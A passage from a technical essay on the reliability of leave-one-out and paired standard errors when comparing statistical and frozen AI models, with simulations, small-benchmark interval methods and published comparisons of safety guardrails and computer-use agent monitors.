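Under this condition, Bayle and colleagues obtain intervals for the average error of the models fitted during cross-validation. These intervals have the right coverage in large samples, for both LOO and ten-fold cross-validation. Many common methods are stable enough for this when assessed alone, including nearest-neighbour methods and some forms of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks.

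Austern and Zhou also cover the expected error over all possible training sets, but under stricter assumptions. They limit the joint effect of replacing two training observations and assume that the variance tends to a limit above zero. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) reaches a similar result for the expected error without the condition on pairs of replacements. The variance assumption can fail in comparisons, because the variance of the difference in scores tends to zero if the two statistical models converge to the same predictions.

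These theorems are consistent with the 31% miss rate that Bates and colleagues found. They describe what happens as the sample grows, and a regression with 1,000 features and 90 observations may not be stable. Bates and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. The theorems are therefore little help to a developer with a few hundred items and a large probe.

For frozen AI models $\gamma$ is exactly zero, so the condition holds for any pair whose score differences vary at all.

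### Two regressions that predict almost alike

Similar predictions are the hardest case for LOO, and Sivula and colleagues analysed them in linear regression, where they could calculate the true elpd difference. They compared two regressions, one of which may include covariates that the other leaves out, and defined the error as the LOO estimate of the difference minus its true value. The error has the form

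$$\text{error}=\varepsilon^{\mathsf T}A\,\varepsilon+b^{\mathsf T}\varepsilon+c,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the vector of noise in the observations, and the matrix $A$, the vector $b$ and the number $c$ depend on the inputs and the true coefficients. If the noise is normal, the linear part $b^{\mathsf T}\varepsilon$ follows a bell curve exactly. The quadratic part does not, because it involves squares and products of the noise. The standard error is trustworthy only if the linear part dominates.

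The simplest example compares a regression without covariates to one with a single covariate that in truth has no effect. Let $z$ be the fitted coefficient divided by its standard error. In large samples, if the regressions assume the correct noise variance, the elpd differences (the simpler regression minus the larger one) are approximately

$$\text{estimate}\approx 1-\tfrac12 z^2,\qquad \text{truth}\approx \tfrac12 z^2,\qquad \text{error}\approx 1-z^2 .$$

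The estimate is the $z^2/2-1$ from the earlier table with its sign reversed. The true value changes with $z$ in the opposite direction because the coefficient is pure noise. The further the coefficient happens to lie from zero, the better the larger regression fits the existing data and the worse it predicts new data.

Since $z$ is a standard normal variable, $z^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whose skewness is $2^{3/2}$. The skewness of the error is therefore $-2^{3/2}$, or about −2.8, whereas a normal distribution has skewness 0. Sivula and colleagues proved that the skewness approaches this value as $n$ grows, so collecting more data does not remove the skew.

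The estimate and the truth are also negatively correlated, as Sivula and colleagues saw in simulations. In the approximation above, they always add up to 1. LOO gives the larger regression a higher score when $z^2$ exceeds 2, which happens in about 16% of data sets, and these are the data sets in which the larger regression predicts worst.

When the covariate does have an effect, the error gains a linear term. If the true effect is $\delta$ standard errors from zero and $w=z-\delta$ is the noise in the fitted coefficient, then

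$$\text{error}\approx 1-w^2-\delta w,\qquad \text{skewness}\approx-\frac{8+6\delta^2}{(2+\delta^2)^{3/2}} .$$

| True effect, in standard errors | Skewness of the error |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.8 |
| 2 | −2.2 |
| 5 | −1.1 |
| 10 | −0.6 |
| 20 | −0.3 |

For any fixed nonzero effect, $\delta$ grows with the square root of $n$. The skewness therefore tends to zero, as Sivula and colleagues also proved, but slowly. Most of it remains when the effect is two standard errors, which is on the edge of statistical significance.

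The comparison of statistical models with and without the AI-identity coefficient has the same structure. If A and B are equally safe, the coefficient's true value is zero, and the LOO standard error is least reliable. This is also when a buyer most needs protection from a false claim. In the actual results, the coefficient was only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so we can't rule out that A and B are equally safe.

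### Why the item-by-item differences do not help

In the example with one useless covariate, the two regressions' scores on an observation differ by approximately the product of that observation's noise, its covariate and the fitted coefficient. The noise and the covariate vary between observations, but the coefficient is the same for all of them. The standard error is based on the spread of these differences, so it measures how much their total would vary if the coefficient were fixed. The skewed error comes from variation in the coefficient across data sets, and a single data set contains only one value of the coefficient, however many observations it has.

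In this example the standard error is approximately $|z|$. That is why comparing one shared unsafe rate with two separate rates gave a standard error of 1.3 when the coefficient was 1.3 standard errors from zero. Because the standard error only repeated $|z|$, it added no information about the uncertainty of the estimate.

As a result, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true difference in about 66% of data sets instead of 95%. It does so only when $|z|$ lies between 0.42 and 2.38. Most of the misses occur when $z$ is close to zero. The true difference is then almost zero and the estimate is close to 1, but the standard error is too small for the interval to include the true difference.

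The Bayesian bootstrap is a common alternative to the normal approximation. It gives the observations random weights, adds up the weighted differences, and repeats this many times to see how the total varies. It can reproduce skewness in the individual differences, but it does not refit the regressions, so every repetition uses the same fitted coefficient. With many observations, the totals form something close to a bell curve around the original estimate. Sivula and colleagues found that the method gave results similar to the normal approximation in all their experiments. They also found that the skewness of the individual differences was only weakly related to the skewness of the error, which rules out a simple correction based on the skewness of the differences.

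When two statistical models make nearly the same predictions, choosing the wrong one reduces predictive accuracy only slightly, so many users of LOO can tolerate these errors. But a certificate has a stated error rate, and a 95% interval with 66% coverage misses the true value 34% of the time instead of 5%.

The mechanism is absent for A and B. The true difference in their unsafe rates does not depend on which items the evaluator drew, so it cannot be correlated with the estimate. The error is a plain sum over items, without a quadratic part.

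### Two stable fits and an unstable comparison

Sivula and colleagues studied the case in which one regression is a special case of the other. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, found a related failure when the two regressions include the same covariates and differ only slightly in how the analyst tuned them. They define relative stability as

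$$r=\frac{n\gamma}{\sigma^2},$$

with $\gamma$ and $\sigma^2$ as in the central limit theorem of 2020, except that $n$ is now the size of a training set. That theorem applies if $r$ tends to zero.

The example is the Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. Much of the proof uses soft-thresholding, a close relative that is easier to analyse. It sets each least-squares coefficient to zero if its size is below $\lambda/n$, and otherwise reduces its size by $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is a penalty chosen by the analyst. Suppose one fit uses $\lambda=\sqrt n$ and the other uses $\lambda=\sqrt n+1$.

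For a covariate with a real effect, the two fits give coefficients that differ by $1/n$, whatever the training data. Their predictions then differ by an amount of order $1/n$, and $\sigma^2$ is of order $1/n^2$. For a covariate with no effect, the least-squares coefficient is noise with a typical size of order $1/\sqrt n$, and so is the cut-off $\lambda/n$. Replacing one training observation moves the coefficient by about $1/n$. With a probability of order $1/\sqrt n$, this small movement takes it across the cut-off, and the gap between the two fits changes by something of order $1/n$. Squaring the change and multiplying by the probability makes $\gamma$ of order $1/(n^2\sqrt n)$. It follows that

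$$r\approx n\times\frac{1/(n^2\sqrt n)}{1/n^2}=\sqrt n .$$

Bayle, Janson and Mackey proved that $r$ grows at least this fast, for both soft-thresholding and the Lasso, whenever at least one covariate has no effect. A single fit is stable because its errors keep varying with the noise in new observations, so its $\sigma^2$ tends to a positive constant. When two fits are compared, most of that noise cancels. This makes a paired comparison precise, but it also makes $\sigma^2$ so small that even a small instability is large relative to it.

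They confirmed the rates in simulations.

| What the analyst assesses | $\sigma^2$ | $\gamma$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft-thresholding fit | constant | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ |
| Two soft-thresholding fits, some covariates without effect | $1/n^2$ | $1/(n^2\sqrt n)$ | $\sqrt n$ |
| Two soft-thresholding fits, all covariates with an effect | $1/n^2$ | $1/n^4$ | $1/n$ |
| Two ridge regressions | $1/n^2$ | $1/n^4$ | $1/n$ |

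Ridge regression shrinks coefficients smoothly and never sets them to exactly zero, so it has no cut-off. Comparisons using ridge regression remain stable, as do those using soft-thresholding if every covariate has an effect. The failure therefore does not affect all paired comparisons.

The simulations used ten-fold cross-validation and ten covariates, six of which had no effect. Training sets ranged from 90 to 90,000 observations. Between 900 and 90,000 observations, $r$ for the comparison grows about tenfold at the observed rate, while $r$ for a single fit falls to about a hundredth of its value. The error of the comparison still looked normally distributed, but with a wider spread than the theorem predicts. The usual variance estimate was also too small, though less so than $\sigma^2$. Results for the Lasso were similar when the procedure chose the penalty from the training data, as analysts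 normally do.

At the largest sample size, Bayle, Janson and Mackey compared actual with intended coverage at every level from 0 to 100%. Coverage was accurate for one Lasso fit but much too low for the difference between two fits. The intervals used the true $\sigma^2$, so a better estimate would not have helped. Their target was also the average error of the models fitted during cross-validation, which is the easier target to cover.

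The same measure explains the previous example with the useless covariate. If the analyst scores the two regressions by squared error, $r$ is approximately $4n$, so this comparison becomes unstable even faster than the Lasso comparison. Similar predictions cause trouble in both cases because $\sigma^2$ shrinks too quickly relative to $\gamma$.

Bayle, Janson and Mackey do not claim that other machine learning methods behave like the Lasso, and they leave open whether an unstable comparison always produces invalid intervals. They advise checking stability before trusting the comparison. They also offer a safe alternative that requires only a valid interval for each fit's error. To get 95% coverage for the difference, the analyst calculates a 97.5% interval for each error, then uses the smallest and largest differences that the two intervals allow as the endpoints.

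This protection widens the interval because it gives up the benefit of pairing. For A and B, the method would give an interval for the difference in unsafe rates from −2.9 to 6.9 percentage points, compared with −0.2 to 4.2 for the paired interval. Comparisons of frozen AI models don't need this protection, because $\gamma$ is zero and therefore $r$ is too. A developer comparing two probes that differ only in the strength of a Lasso penalty has more reason to consider it.

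### The degenerate case of Vuong's test

Econometricians met a version of this problem much earlier. In 1989 Quang Vuong proposed a test that compares two statistical models by the difference in their maximised log likelihoods. The test divides that difference by a standard error calculated from the individual observations, much as a LOO comparison does. In large samples, the ratio follows a bell curve if the best-fitting versions of the two models give different predictions.

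If the best-fitting versions of the two statistical models are identical, the variance of the individual differences tends to zero. This degenerate case always arises when one model is a special case of the other and the simpler one is correct. Twice the log likelihood difference then follows a weighted sum of chi-squared variables instead of a bell curve. Vuong proposed testing first whether the variance is zero, and using the bell curve only if that hypothesis is rejected.

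The regression with a useless covariate shows what happens without this first step. The log likelihood difference is $z^2/2$ and its standard error is about $|z|$, so the test statistic is $|z|/2$. It exceeds 1.96 only if $|z|$ exceeds 3.92, which happens in fewer than one data set in 10,000, although the nominal error rate is 5%. Using the bell curve here makes the test reject far too rarely, whereas the LOO interval for the same two regressions was too narrow. The errors differ because Vuong's test compares the best versions of the statistical models, which are equally good here, while the elpd difference compares the fitted versions, and the larger regression has a noisy coefficient that makes it worse.

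Vuong's first step has no real counterpart for frozen AI models. The variance of their score differences is zero only if the difference is the same on every item in the population. With scores of 0 and 1, this means either that the two models always receive the same verdict or that one is judged safe on every item and the other unsafe on every item. In both cases the average difference on the benchmark equals the average difference in the population.

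### The ordinary central limit theorem, and its speed

All these failures come from refitting. When the two AI models are frozen and the items are drawn independently from one population, the ordinary central limit theorem applies if the score differences have finite variance. For safe-or-unsafe scores, that variance cannot exceed 1. Sivula and colleagues make the same point about independent test data in general, but warn that the error can still be far from normal in a finite sample.

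The Berry–Esseen theorem puts a limit on how far. For a sum of $n$ independent differences $d_i$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_d^2$, probabilities calculated from the bell curve are wrong by at most

$$0.47\times\frac{\mathbb E|d_i-\mu|^3}{\sigma_d^3\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose a proportion $q$ of items is discordant and the two AI models are almost equally safe. The third moment and the variance are then both close to $q$, so the limit is about $0.47/\sqrt{nq}$. It depends on the size of the benchmark only through $nq$, the expected number of discordant items.

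With the example's 20 discordant items, the theorem guarantees only that the normal approximation is within about 10 percentage points of the exact test. The actual gap was about 2 points. A benchmark of 12,000 items with the same proportions would have 600 discordant items, and the theorem would guarantee a gap of at most about 2 points. Guaranteeing 1 point would require about 2,200 discordant items, or 44,000 items in all.

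The approximation is worse for safer AI models. If two of them disagree on one item in 1,000, they will disagree on about 12 items in a benchmark of 12,000, which is fewer than A and B disagreed on in 400. The approximation can be even worse for the log score. Even if the score's variance is finite, a sum that depends mainly on two items in 400, like D's in the earlier example, will not have a bell-shaped distribution.

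The formula fails when the sample contains no discordant items. If two AI models disagree on 0.5% of items in the population, a sample of 400 items will contain no disagreements about 13% of the time. The paired standard error will then be exactly zero, which, taken literally, would mean that the evaluator knows the two models to be equally safe. An exact binomial calculation is more sensible. With no disagreements in 400 independent items, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the models disagree on fewer than about 0.75% of items in the population, and so that their unsafe rates differ by less than 0.75 percentage points in either direction. However, this limit is too wide to show which model is safer when each is unsafe on 0.5% of items.

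## Simulations in which the true difference is known

The theorems mostly describe very large samples or simple regressions, but simulations can show how wrong a standard error is likely to be with 30, 100 or 400 observations. The researcher writes the process that generates the data, so they can calculate the true difference and check whether a confidence interval contains it, which an evaluator comparing two real AI models can't do.

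### Nested regressions, with and without an outlier

Sivula and colleagues simulated data from a linear regression with two covariates. The first covariate always had an effect of 1, and the effect of the second ranged upwards from zero. They compared a regression that used only the first covariate with one that used both. For each combination of effect and sample size, they generated 2,000 data sets, with sample sizes between 16 and 1,024 observations. To find the true elpd difference for each data set, they scored the two fitted regressions on 4,000 new data sets of the same size. In some settings they also turned one observation into an outlier by moving its mean 20 standard deviations away.

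Their calibration test uses the whole bell curve implied by the estimate and its standard error. For each data set, they calculated how much of the area under the curve lay on one side of the true difference. If the curves are right, the true difference falls in the lowest tenth of that area in a tenth of the data sets, in the next tenth equally often, and so on.

| Setting | Standard error compared with the actual spread of the errors |
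|---|---|
| No outlier, weak or no effect | Mostly too small |
| No outlier, few observations | Mostly too small |
| No outlier, clear effect and many observations | About right |
| One extreme outlier | Too small in some settings, much too large in others |

Without an outlier, the LOO estimate had little bias at any sample size, so the problem was the stated uncertainty. With an outlier, the estimate was usually biased too, often towards zero or past it to the wrong sign. For example, with 128 observations and an effect of 1, LOO almost always picked the regression that predicted worse. A more accurate standard error would have made this worse by putting a narrower interval around the wrong answer. Sivula and colleagues therefore consider the inflated standard errors acceptable in such cases.

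The outlier improved calibration in one setting, which had 512 observations and a second covariate with no effect. There, the outlier widened the spread of the errors and reduced their skewness, and these effects outweighed the bias it added. Good calibration in one setting is therefore weak evidence that the method is sound in another.

Sivula and colleagues repeated the exercise with six variants, with 1,000 data sets each: fixed covariate values, five shared covariates instead of one, a hierarchical regression with four groups, a Poisson regression for counts, a spline for curved relationships, and ten-fold cross-validation. The pattern was much the same, except that in the hierarchical regression the estimate and the true difference rose and fell together, depending on how much the groups happened to differ. With 128 observations and an effect of 0.5, the bell curve fitted the errors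 well in the variants. In the original linear regression, an effect of that size corresponds to an elpd difference of about 14, so the two models were not close.

None of these experiments used yes-or-no outcomes. Sivula and colleagues think the model types they covered probably account for more than 90% of applied Bayesian work, and they expect similar behaviour in other types. But an analyst who compares logistic regressions of safe and unsafe responses, when only a few per cent are unsafe, relies on that expectation.

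### The rules of 4, of 100 and of doubling

Vehtari summarizes the findings by saying that the standard error is quite reliable if the elpd difference is larger than 4, there are more than 100 observations, and neither statistical model is badly misspecified.

The first condition is included because choosing the wrong statistical model reduces predictive accuracy only slightly when the difference is below 4. A difference that small may still matter for safety. Vehtari links this threshold to the weights that statisticians give models when averaging their predictions. It is a convention for what counts as a small gain, and calibration does not suddenly improve there.

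The figure of 100 is equally loose, since Sivula and colleagues write "say n < 100". The third condition is harder to apply because it has no number. The analyst has to compare the fitted model's predictions with the data and look for observations that the model can't account for.

Sivula and colleagues suggest doubling the standard error as a cautious check when there are few observations. They base the factor of 2 on a limit in Bengio and Grandvalet's equations for the variance. Doubling allows for a standard error that is too small but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. In the earlier example of a regression with one useless covariate, the 95% interval contained the true difference in 66% of data sets. Doubling the standard error raises this to about 81%, so the interval still misses the true difference in about 19% of data sets instead of 5%.

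These rules were meant for statistical models that the analyst refits, and they don't transfer well to frozen AI models. A and B answered 400 items, which satisfies the rule of 100, but only 20 of those items gave any information about which model is safer. The rule of 4 is for differences in log score. If the score is instead the number of safe responses, a difference of 4 is four items, and the rule has no particular meaning.

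### Primate milk and the software's warnings

In their smallest case study, Sivula and colleagues tried to predict the energy content of milk in 17 primate species from the share of the brain that is neocortex and the logarithm of female body mass. A regression with both covariates had an elpd 4.2 higher than one with neither, with a standard error of 2.4. Under the normal approximation, the probability that the larger regression predicts better is 0.96. Doubling the standard error lowers it to 0.81. Sivula and colleagues call this "quite good" for 17 observations but recommend more data.

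Vehtari and Bockting (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, refitted the same regressions with different software.

| Analysis of the milk data | Elpd difference | Standard error | Probability | Probability after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivula and colleagues | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Vehtari and Bockting | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The probabilities hardly changed, but the two estimates of the difference, 4.2 and 3.3, fell on opposite sides of the threshold of 4. Sivula and colleagues considered 4.2 large enough that similar predictions were not a concern, while Vehtari and Bockting considered 3.3 small enough to say there was no practical or statistical difference. Analysts can use the threshold as a rough guide, but it would be a poor basis for a certificate because it led to opposite conclusions about the same 17 species.

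The coefficients are more informative here, as they were for A and B. In the regression with both covariates, the 95% intervals for their coefficients are 1.1 to 3.7 and −0.12 to −0.04, so both exclude zero. Neither covariate is much use alone, because larger-brained primates also tend to be heavier and the two effects partly cancel.

Vehtari and Bockting describe how the loo package, the standard software for the method in the programming language R, now reports such cases. Since version 2.10.0, its comparison table has included the probability that each statistical model predicts worse than the best one, and two columns of warnings. The first shows "N < 100" when there are few observations and "|elpd_diff| < 4" when the difference is small. If both apply, it shows only "N < 100", since a small sample already makes the standard error unreliable. The second reports observations that influence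 the fit so much that the software's shortcut for leaving them out may be inaccurate.

Every comparison for the milk data carries the warning "N < 100", and the warning is needed. The regression with body mass alone is 3.1 behind the best model, with a standard error of 1.1, and the table gives a probability of 1.00 that it is worse. Doubling the standard error reduces this probability to 0.92. Vehtari and Bockting add that doubling does not correct the skewness and only gives some idea of how sensitive the probability is.

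Their second example, which shows what the warnings can miss, uses the reaction times of 18 people whose sleep was restricted to three hours a night. One regression lets each person have their own baseline, and another also lets each person slow down at their own rate. Under the assumption of normal noise, the second regression's elpd was 14 higher, with a standard error of 9.7 and a probability of 0.92 that it predicts better. There were more than 100 observations and the difference was well above 4, and both warning columns were blank once the software had refitted the regressions exactly for the most influential observations.

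But the data contained outliers, which Vehtari and Bockting found by plotting predictions against observations. When they switched to a noise distribution that tolerates extreme values, the difference rose to 45 and the standard error fell to 8.6, so the difference was about five standard errors instead of one and a half. The outliers had hidden a large difference that the numerical rules could not detect. Here the outliers made the analysis too cautious, but in the simulation with 128 observations one outlier reversed the answer.

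### Intervals for small AI benchmarks

Sivula and colleagues studied refitted regressions, whereas Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations of frozen AI models. They argue that evaluators should not use the normal approximation on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Such benchmarks are increasingly common, because difficult tasks with expert answers are expensive to write. In one of their real examples, a 20-question test of tool use, the usual formula gave some AI models intervals that extended beyond 100% accuracy and others intervals of zero width.

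Each experiment drew 100 values for an AI model's true accuracy and simulated 200 sets of results for each value at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), which makes 80,000 simulated benchmarks. Coverage, the share of each kind of interval that contained the true accuracy, was almost identical across five repetitions with different random seeds.

In the simplest experiment, the items were independent and every true accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally likely. With 100 items, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer items. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times, did no better. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval stayed close to 95% coverage at every sample size. The Wilson interval uses the standard error implied by each candidate accuracy instead of the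 one estimated from the sample, and the Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally plausible.

The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all accuracies, and it can be much larger on safety benchmarks, where accuracies tend to be at one extreme. Suppose an AI model's true unsafe rate is 1% and the benchmark has 100 independent items. The model will give no unsafe responses 37% of the time, and the usual interval will then run from zero to zero and miss the true rate. Summing the binomial probabilities shows that the usual 95% interval has a coverage of 63%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals reach 92% in the same case.

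#### Comparing two AI models on the same items

Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons by drawing each AI model's accuracy at random, along with a usually positive correlation between the two models' results. On small benchmarks, every non-Bayesian method, including the paired standard error, fell well short of the intended coverage. They recommend instead drawing thousands of combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, weighting each by how well it fits the observed table of results, and calculating the interval from the weighted draws. An unpaired Bayesian interval is easier to calculate and still reasonable, but it is usually wider.

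Two AI models with accuracies drawn this way differ by 33 percentage points on average, so we can infer little from the main results about a gap of 2 points. In a further experiment, closer to a safety comparison, Bowyer and colleagues fixed one model's accuracy, for example at 95%, and set the other's equal to it or 3 or 8 points lower. The paired normal interval and the Bayesian interval had very similar coverage when the two models were equally accurate, but the Bayesian interval was more robust as the gap widened.

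Part of the explanation may be that an interval containing only zero is correct when the true difference is zero. Suppose two AI models disagree on 1% of items and a benchmark samples 100 items. In 37% of such samples the models never disagree, so the interval contains only zero. That interval is correct if the models are equally safe, but wrong if all the disagreements favour one model, because the true difference is then 1 percentage point. Good coverage for equally safe models therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage when one is slightly safer.

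*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests more methods on both simulated and real data, and recommends a simpler one for paired safe-or-unsafe scores. The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary item to each of the two kinds of disagreement, then applies almost the usual formula. Its coverage was at least 90% in every setting. A rival method gave tighter intervals with about the right coverage overall, but its coverage fell to 80% in its worst setting, which the paper treats as unacceptable. Worst-case coverage is the right priority for a certificate, because the buyer has only one comparison and does not benefit from good coverage on average.

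For A and B, the Bonett–Price interval runs from −0.3 to 4.3 percentage points, compared with −0.2 to 4.2 from the normal approximation. The choice makes little difference with 20 discordant items. With no discordant items, the normal interval would have zero width, while the Bonett–Price interval would extend 0.7 points either side of zero.

A benchmark can also be too small to detect a true difference even when coverage is accurate. Kotawala gives a formula for the number of paired items an evaluator needs. If the true proportions were those observed for A and B, a two-sided test at the 5% level would need about 970 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

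#### Clustered items

Benchmarks often contain several questions about one passage or scenario. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this by giving each cluster its own success rate, scattered around the AI model's overall rate. Items in the same cluster were strongly correlated, at about 0.6 on average. Miller recommends a clustered standard error for such data, which adds the products of the deviations of items in the same cluster. This correction also fell short of the intended coverage on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian analysis with a separate success rate for each cluster reached that coverage at every benchmark size.

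That comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian analysis, which assumed the same structure that generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by drawing the overall rates from different distributions without changing the analysis. With independent items, the Bayesian intervals were too wide when there were few items, which is a cautious error, and it soon shrank with more data. With clustered items, their coverage stayed close to ideal. However, these tests changed the typical success rate and still assumed that the analyst knows which items belong together.

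#### Whether a few hundred items are enough

The normal approximation works well when its assumptions hold and the sample is large, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of items. But they argue that it is hard to tell in advance when a sample is large enough, and that their alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks. The slowest of their Bayesian calculations took about a fifth of a second, which is negligible compared with the time needed to run the AI models.

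They also decline to give a minimum number of items for the approximation to be safe. This seems right for paired comparisons, where the approximation's accuracy depends on the number of discordant items.

### A rare failure that satisfies both numerical rules

The better intervals above are all for scores of 0 and 1, where the worst possible result on one item is known. With other scores, the standard error can fail completely when a severe failure is rare. Suppose E and F are frozen AI models, and E's log score is 0.01 higher than F's on 998 of every 1,000 items in the population and 6 lower on the other 2. A gap of 6 means E is about 400 times less likely than F to give a safe answer. Per 1,000 items, E gains 9.98 and loses 12, so its log score is worse on average.

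An evaluator draws 800 items independently from this population. The probability that the sample contains no bad items is $0.998^{800}$, or 0.20. In that case E is ahead by 0.01 on every item, so the total difference is 8, and the standard error is zero because the item differences are identical. The true expected difference for 800 items is −1.6.

| Bad items in the benchmark | Probability | Estimated difference, E minus F | Standard error |
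|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | +8.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.32 | +2.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.26 | −4.0 | 8.5 |
| 3 or more | 0.22 | −10.0 or lower | 10.4 or higher |

The result in the first row satisfies both numerical rules, because the difference is larger than 4 and there are more than 100 items. Doubling the standard error has no effect because it is zero. A plot of the item differences would show no outliers. The Bayesian bootstrap can't help either, because it only reweights the observed differences. Sivula and colleagues mention this limitation for distributions with extreme values.

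If the benchmark contains at least one bad item, the standard error rises to 6 and the evaluator can see that the comparison is uncertain. The 95% interval covers the true value in about 80% of samples, and nearly all the misses come from the first row. The standard error is therefore wrong when the evaluator has the least reason to doubt it. Sivula and colleagues' outlier, by contrast, was present in the data, so a careful analyst could find it.

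None of this involves refitting, so any standard error calculated from the spread of the observed scores has the same weakness. The central limit theorem still applies to E and F, but 800 items are far too few for it to be useful. An evaluator needs about 1,500 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad item, and about 68,000 for the true difference to reach 1.96 standard errors.

A more realistic interval has to allow for items the evaluator has not seen. If a sample of 800 items contains no bad ones, bad items could still make up as much as 0.37% of the population, at 95% confidence. If E can never lose more than 6 on an item, the expected difference for 800 items then lies between −10 and 8, so the evaluator can't say which AI model is better. The log score has no lower limit, so the 6 has to be an assumption about how bad the worst failure can be.

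Counting unsafe responses could reverse the ranking of E and F, as it did for C and D. The same problem also arises with a score that measures harm, if E does slightly less harm than F on ordinary requests but very serious harm on 2 in 1,000. Searching for those requests deliberately would be a better way to find them than random sampling, but the usual standard error would not apply because the requests found would not be a random sample.

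### What the simulated items have in common

In all these simulations, the test items and the future cases come from the same process. Sivula and colleagues say they do not consider shifts between the data and later use. The scores are also correct by construction, whereas a real safety benchmark relies on human or AI judges, who make mistakes.

The simulated items are either independent or belong to clusters that the analyst can identify. In real benchmarks, the clusters may be unknown, because developers often adapt new items from old ones or ask a language model to produce hundreds of variations, and may not record which came from which. An evaluator who doesn't know the clusters cannot use the Bayesian analysis that worked in Bowyer and colleagues' experiment. The remaining methods treat the items as independent, and in that experiment they understated the uncertainty even with 100 items.

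## Published safety comparisons that report uncertainty

Published comparisons show how wide the intervals are on real items and which reported gaps exceed the uncertainty. They can't show whether an interval has the right coverage, because the true difference is unknown. In the safety studies below, from 2025 and 2026, the researchers calculated uncertainty from the item scores of frozen AI models, but none used a leave-one-out standard error for the comparison. Several of the studies compare how well AI models detect unsafe content or actions, rather than how safely the models behave.

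### Four monitors of a computer-use agent

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested four guardrails for computer-use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by clicking and typing on a computer. A guardrail is a second system that checks requests, responses or actions and can block them. Each guardrail received the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed next action, and classified the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The test used 324 proposed actions, which human annotators had labelled from the same information. Three of the guardrails were general AI models with a safety prompt. The fourth was DeAction, an existing guardrail design, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

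A paired bootstrap gives the interval for the difference in accuracy between two guardrails. Each of its 10,000 repetitions draws 324 items at random with replacement, scores both guardrails on them, and records the difference. The interval is the middle 95% of these differences.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.1 | 16.6 ± 5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7 ± 5.2 |
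| Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeAction | 21.9 ± 5.6 |
| GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1 ± 6.2 |
| GPT 5.1 and DeAction | 5.3 ± 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeAction | 2.2 ± 5.6 |

Gemini's lead is clear in all three comparisons, but the order of the other three guardrails could be due to chance. It would take about 1,300 items for the confidence interval around an observed gap of 3.1 points to exclude zero.

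The two systems also differed in how well they recognised unsafe actions, which matters more for safety than overall accuracy. Of the 128 unsafe actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the ordinary prompt recognised 48% and DeAction 21%. That gap is more than three standard errors from zero, however much the two sets of correct answers overlap. DeAction did better on allowed and unrelated actions, which narrowed the overall accuracy gap to 2.2 ± 5.6. A buyer who looked only at that overall gap could wrongly conclude that the two were interchangeable.

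### One guardrail on eight multilingual test sets

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their guardrail, BabelGuard-7B, with PolyGuard-Qwen, which had the highest average score of 11 existing guardrails. They used eight test sets of very different sizes. For example, XSafety has about 28,000 instances in 10 languages, while CSRT has 315 prompts that mix languages.

The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the guardrail flags). Zhao and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, again with 10,000 draws, because the paired formula for a sum does not apply directly to F1, which isn't an average of item scores.

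| Test set | BabelGuard-7B | PolyGuard-Qwen | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardPrompts, responses | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| MultiJail | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Nemotron, queries | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Nemotron, responses | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, queries | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| XSafety | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
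| RTP-LX | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| CSRT | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.02 to 0.04 |

BabelGuard-7B is clearly ahead on the first four sets, and the intervals for the other four include zero. Two of the clear results look odd. The observed difference is normally near the middle of a bootstrap interval, but it is at the very top for PolyGuardPrompts responses (0.13) and near the bottom for Nemotron responses (0.07). Rounding is too small to explain this.

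The gains on the two Nemotron sets also likely reflect more than general skill, since BabelGuard's training data included 25,000 examples from the Nemotron training set. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only on their own benchmark's training data, it scored 0.87 on Nemotron queries and 0.80 on responses, compared with 0.86 and 0.85 for PolyGuard-Qwen. Its lead shrank to 0.01 on queries and reversed on responses. The bootstrap measures how much scores vary with the choice of test items, so it cannot detect whether a model was trained on similar items.

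MultiJail has a different limitation. It contains only unsafe prompts, so a guardrail that flagged everything would get a perfect F1. BabelGuard's F1 lead of 0.07 corresponds to flagging about 74% of the prompts instead of 64%, but an evaluator would also need safe prompts to know whether it is the better detector.

### Ten guardrails and 45 comparisons

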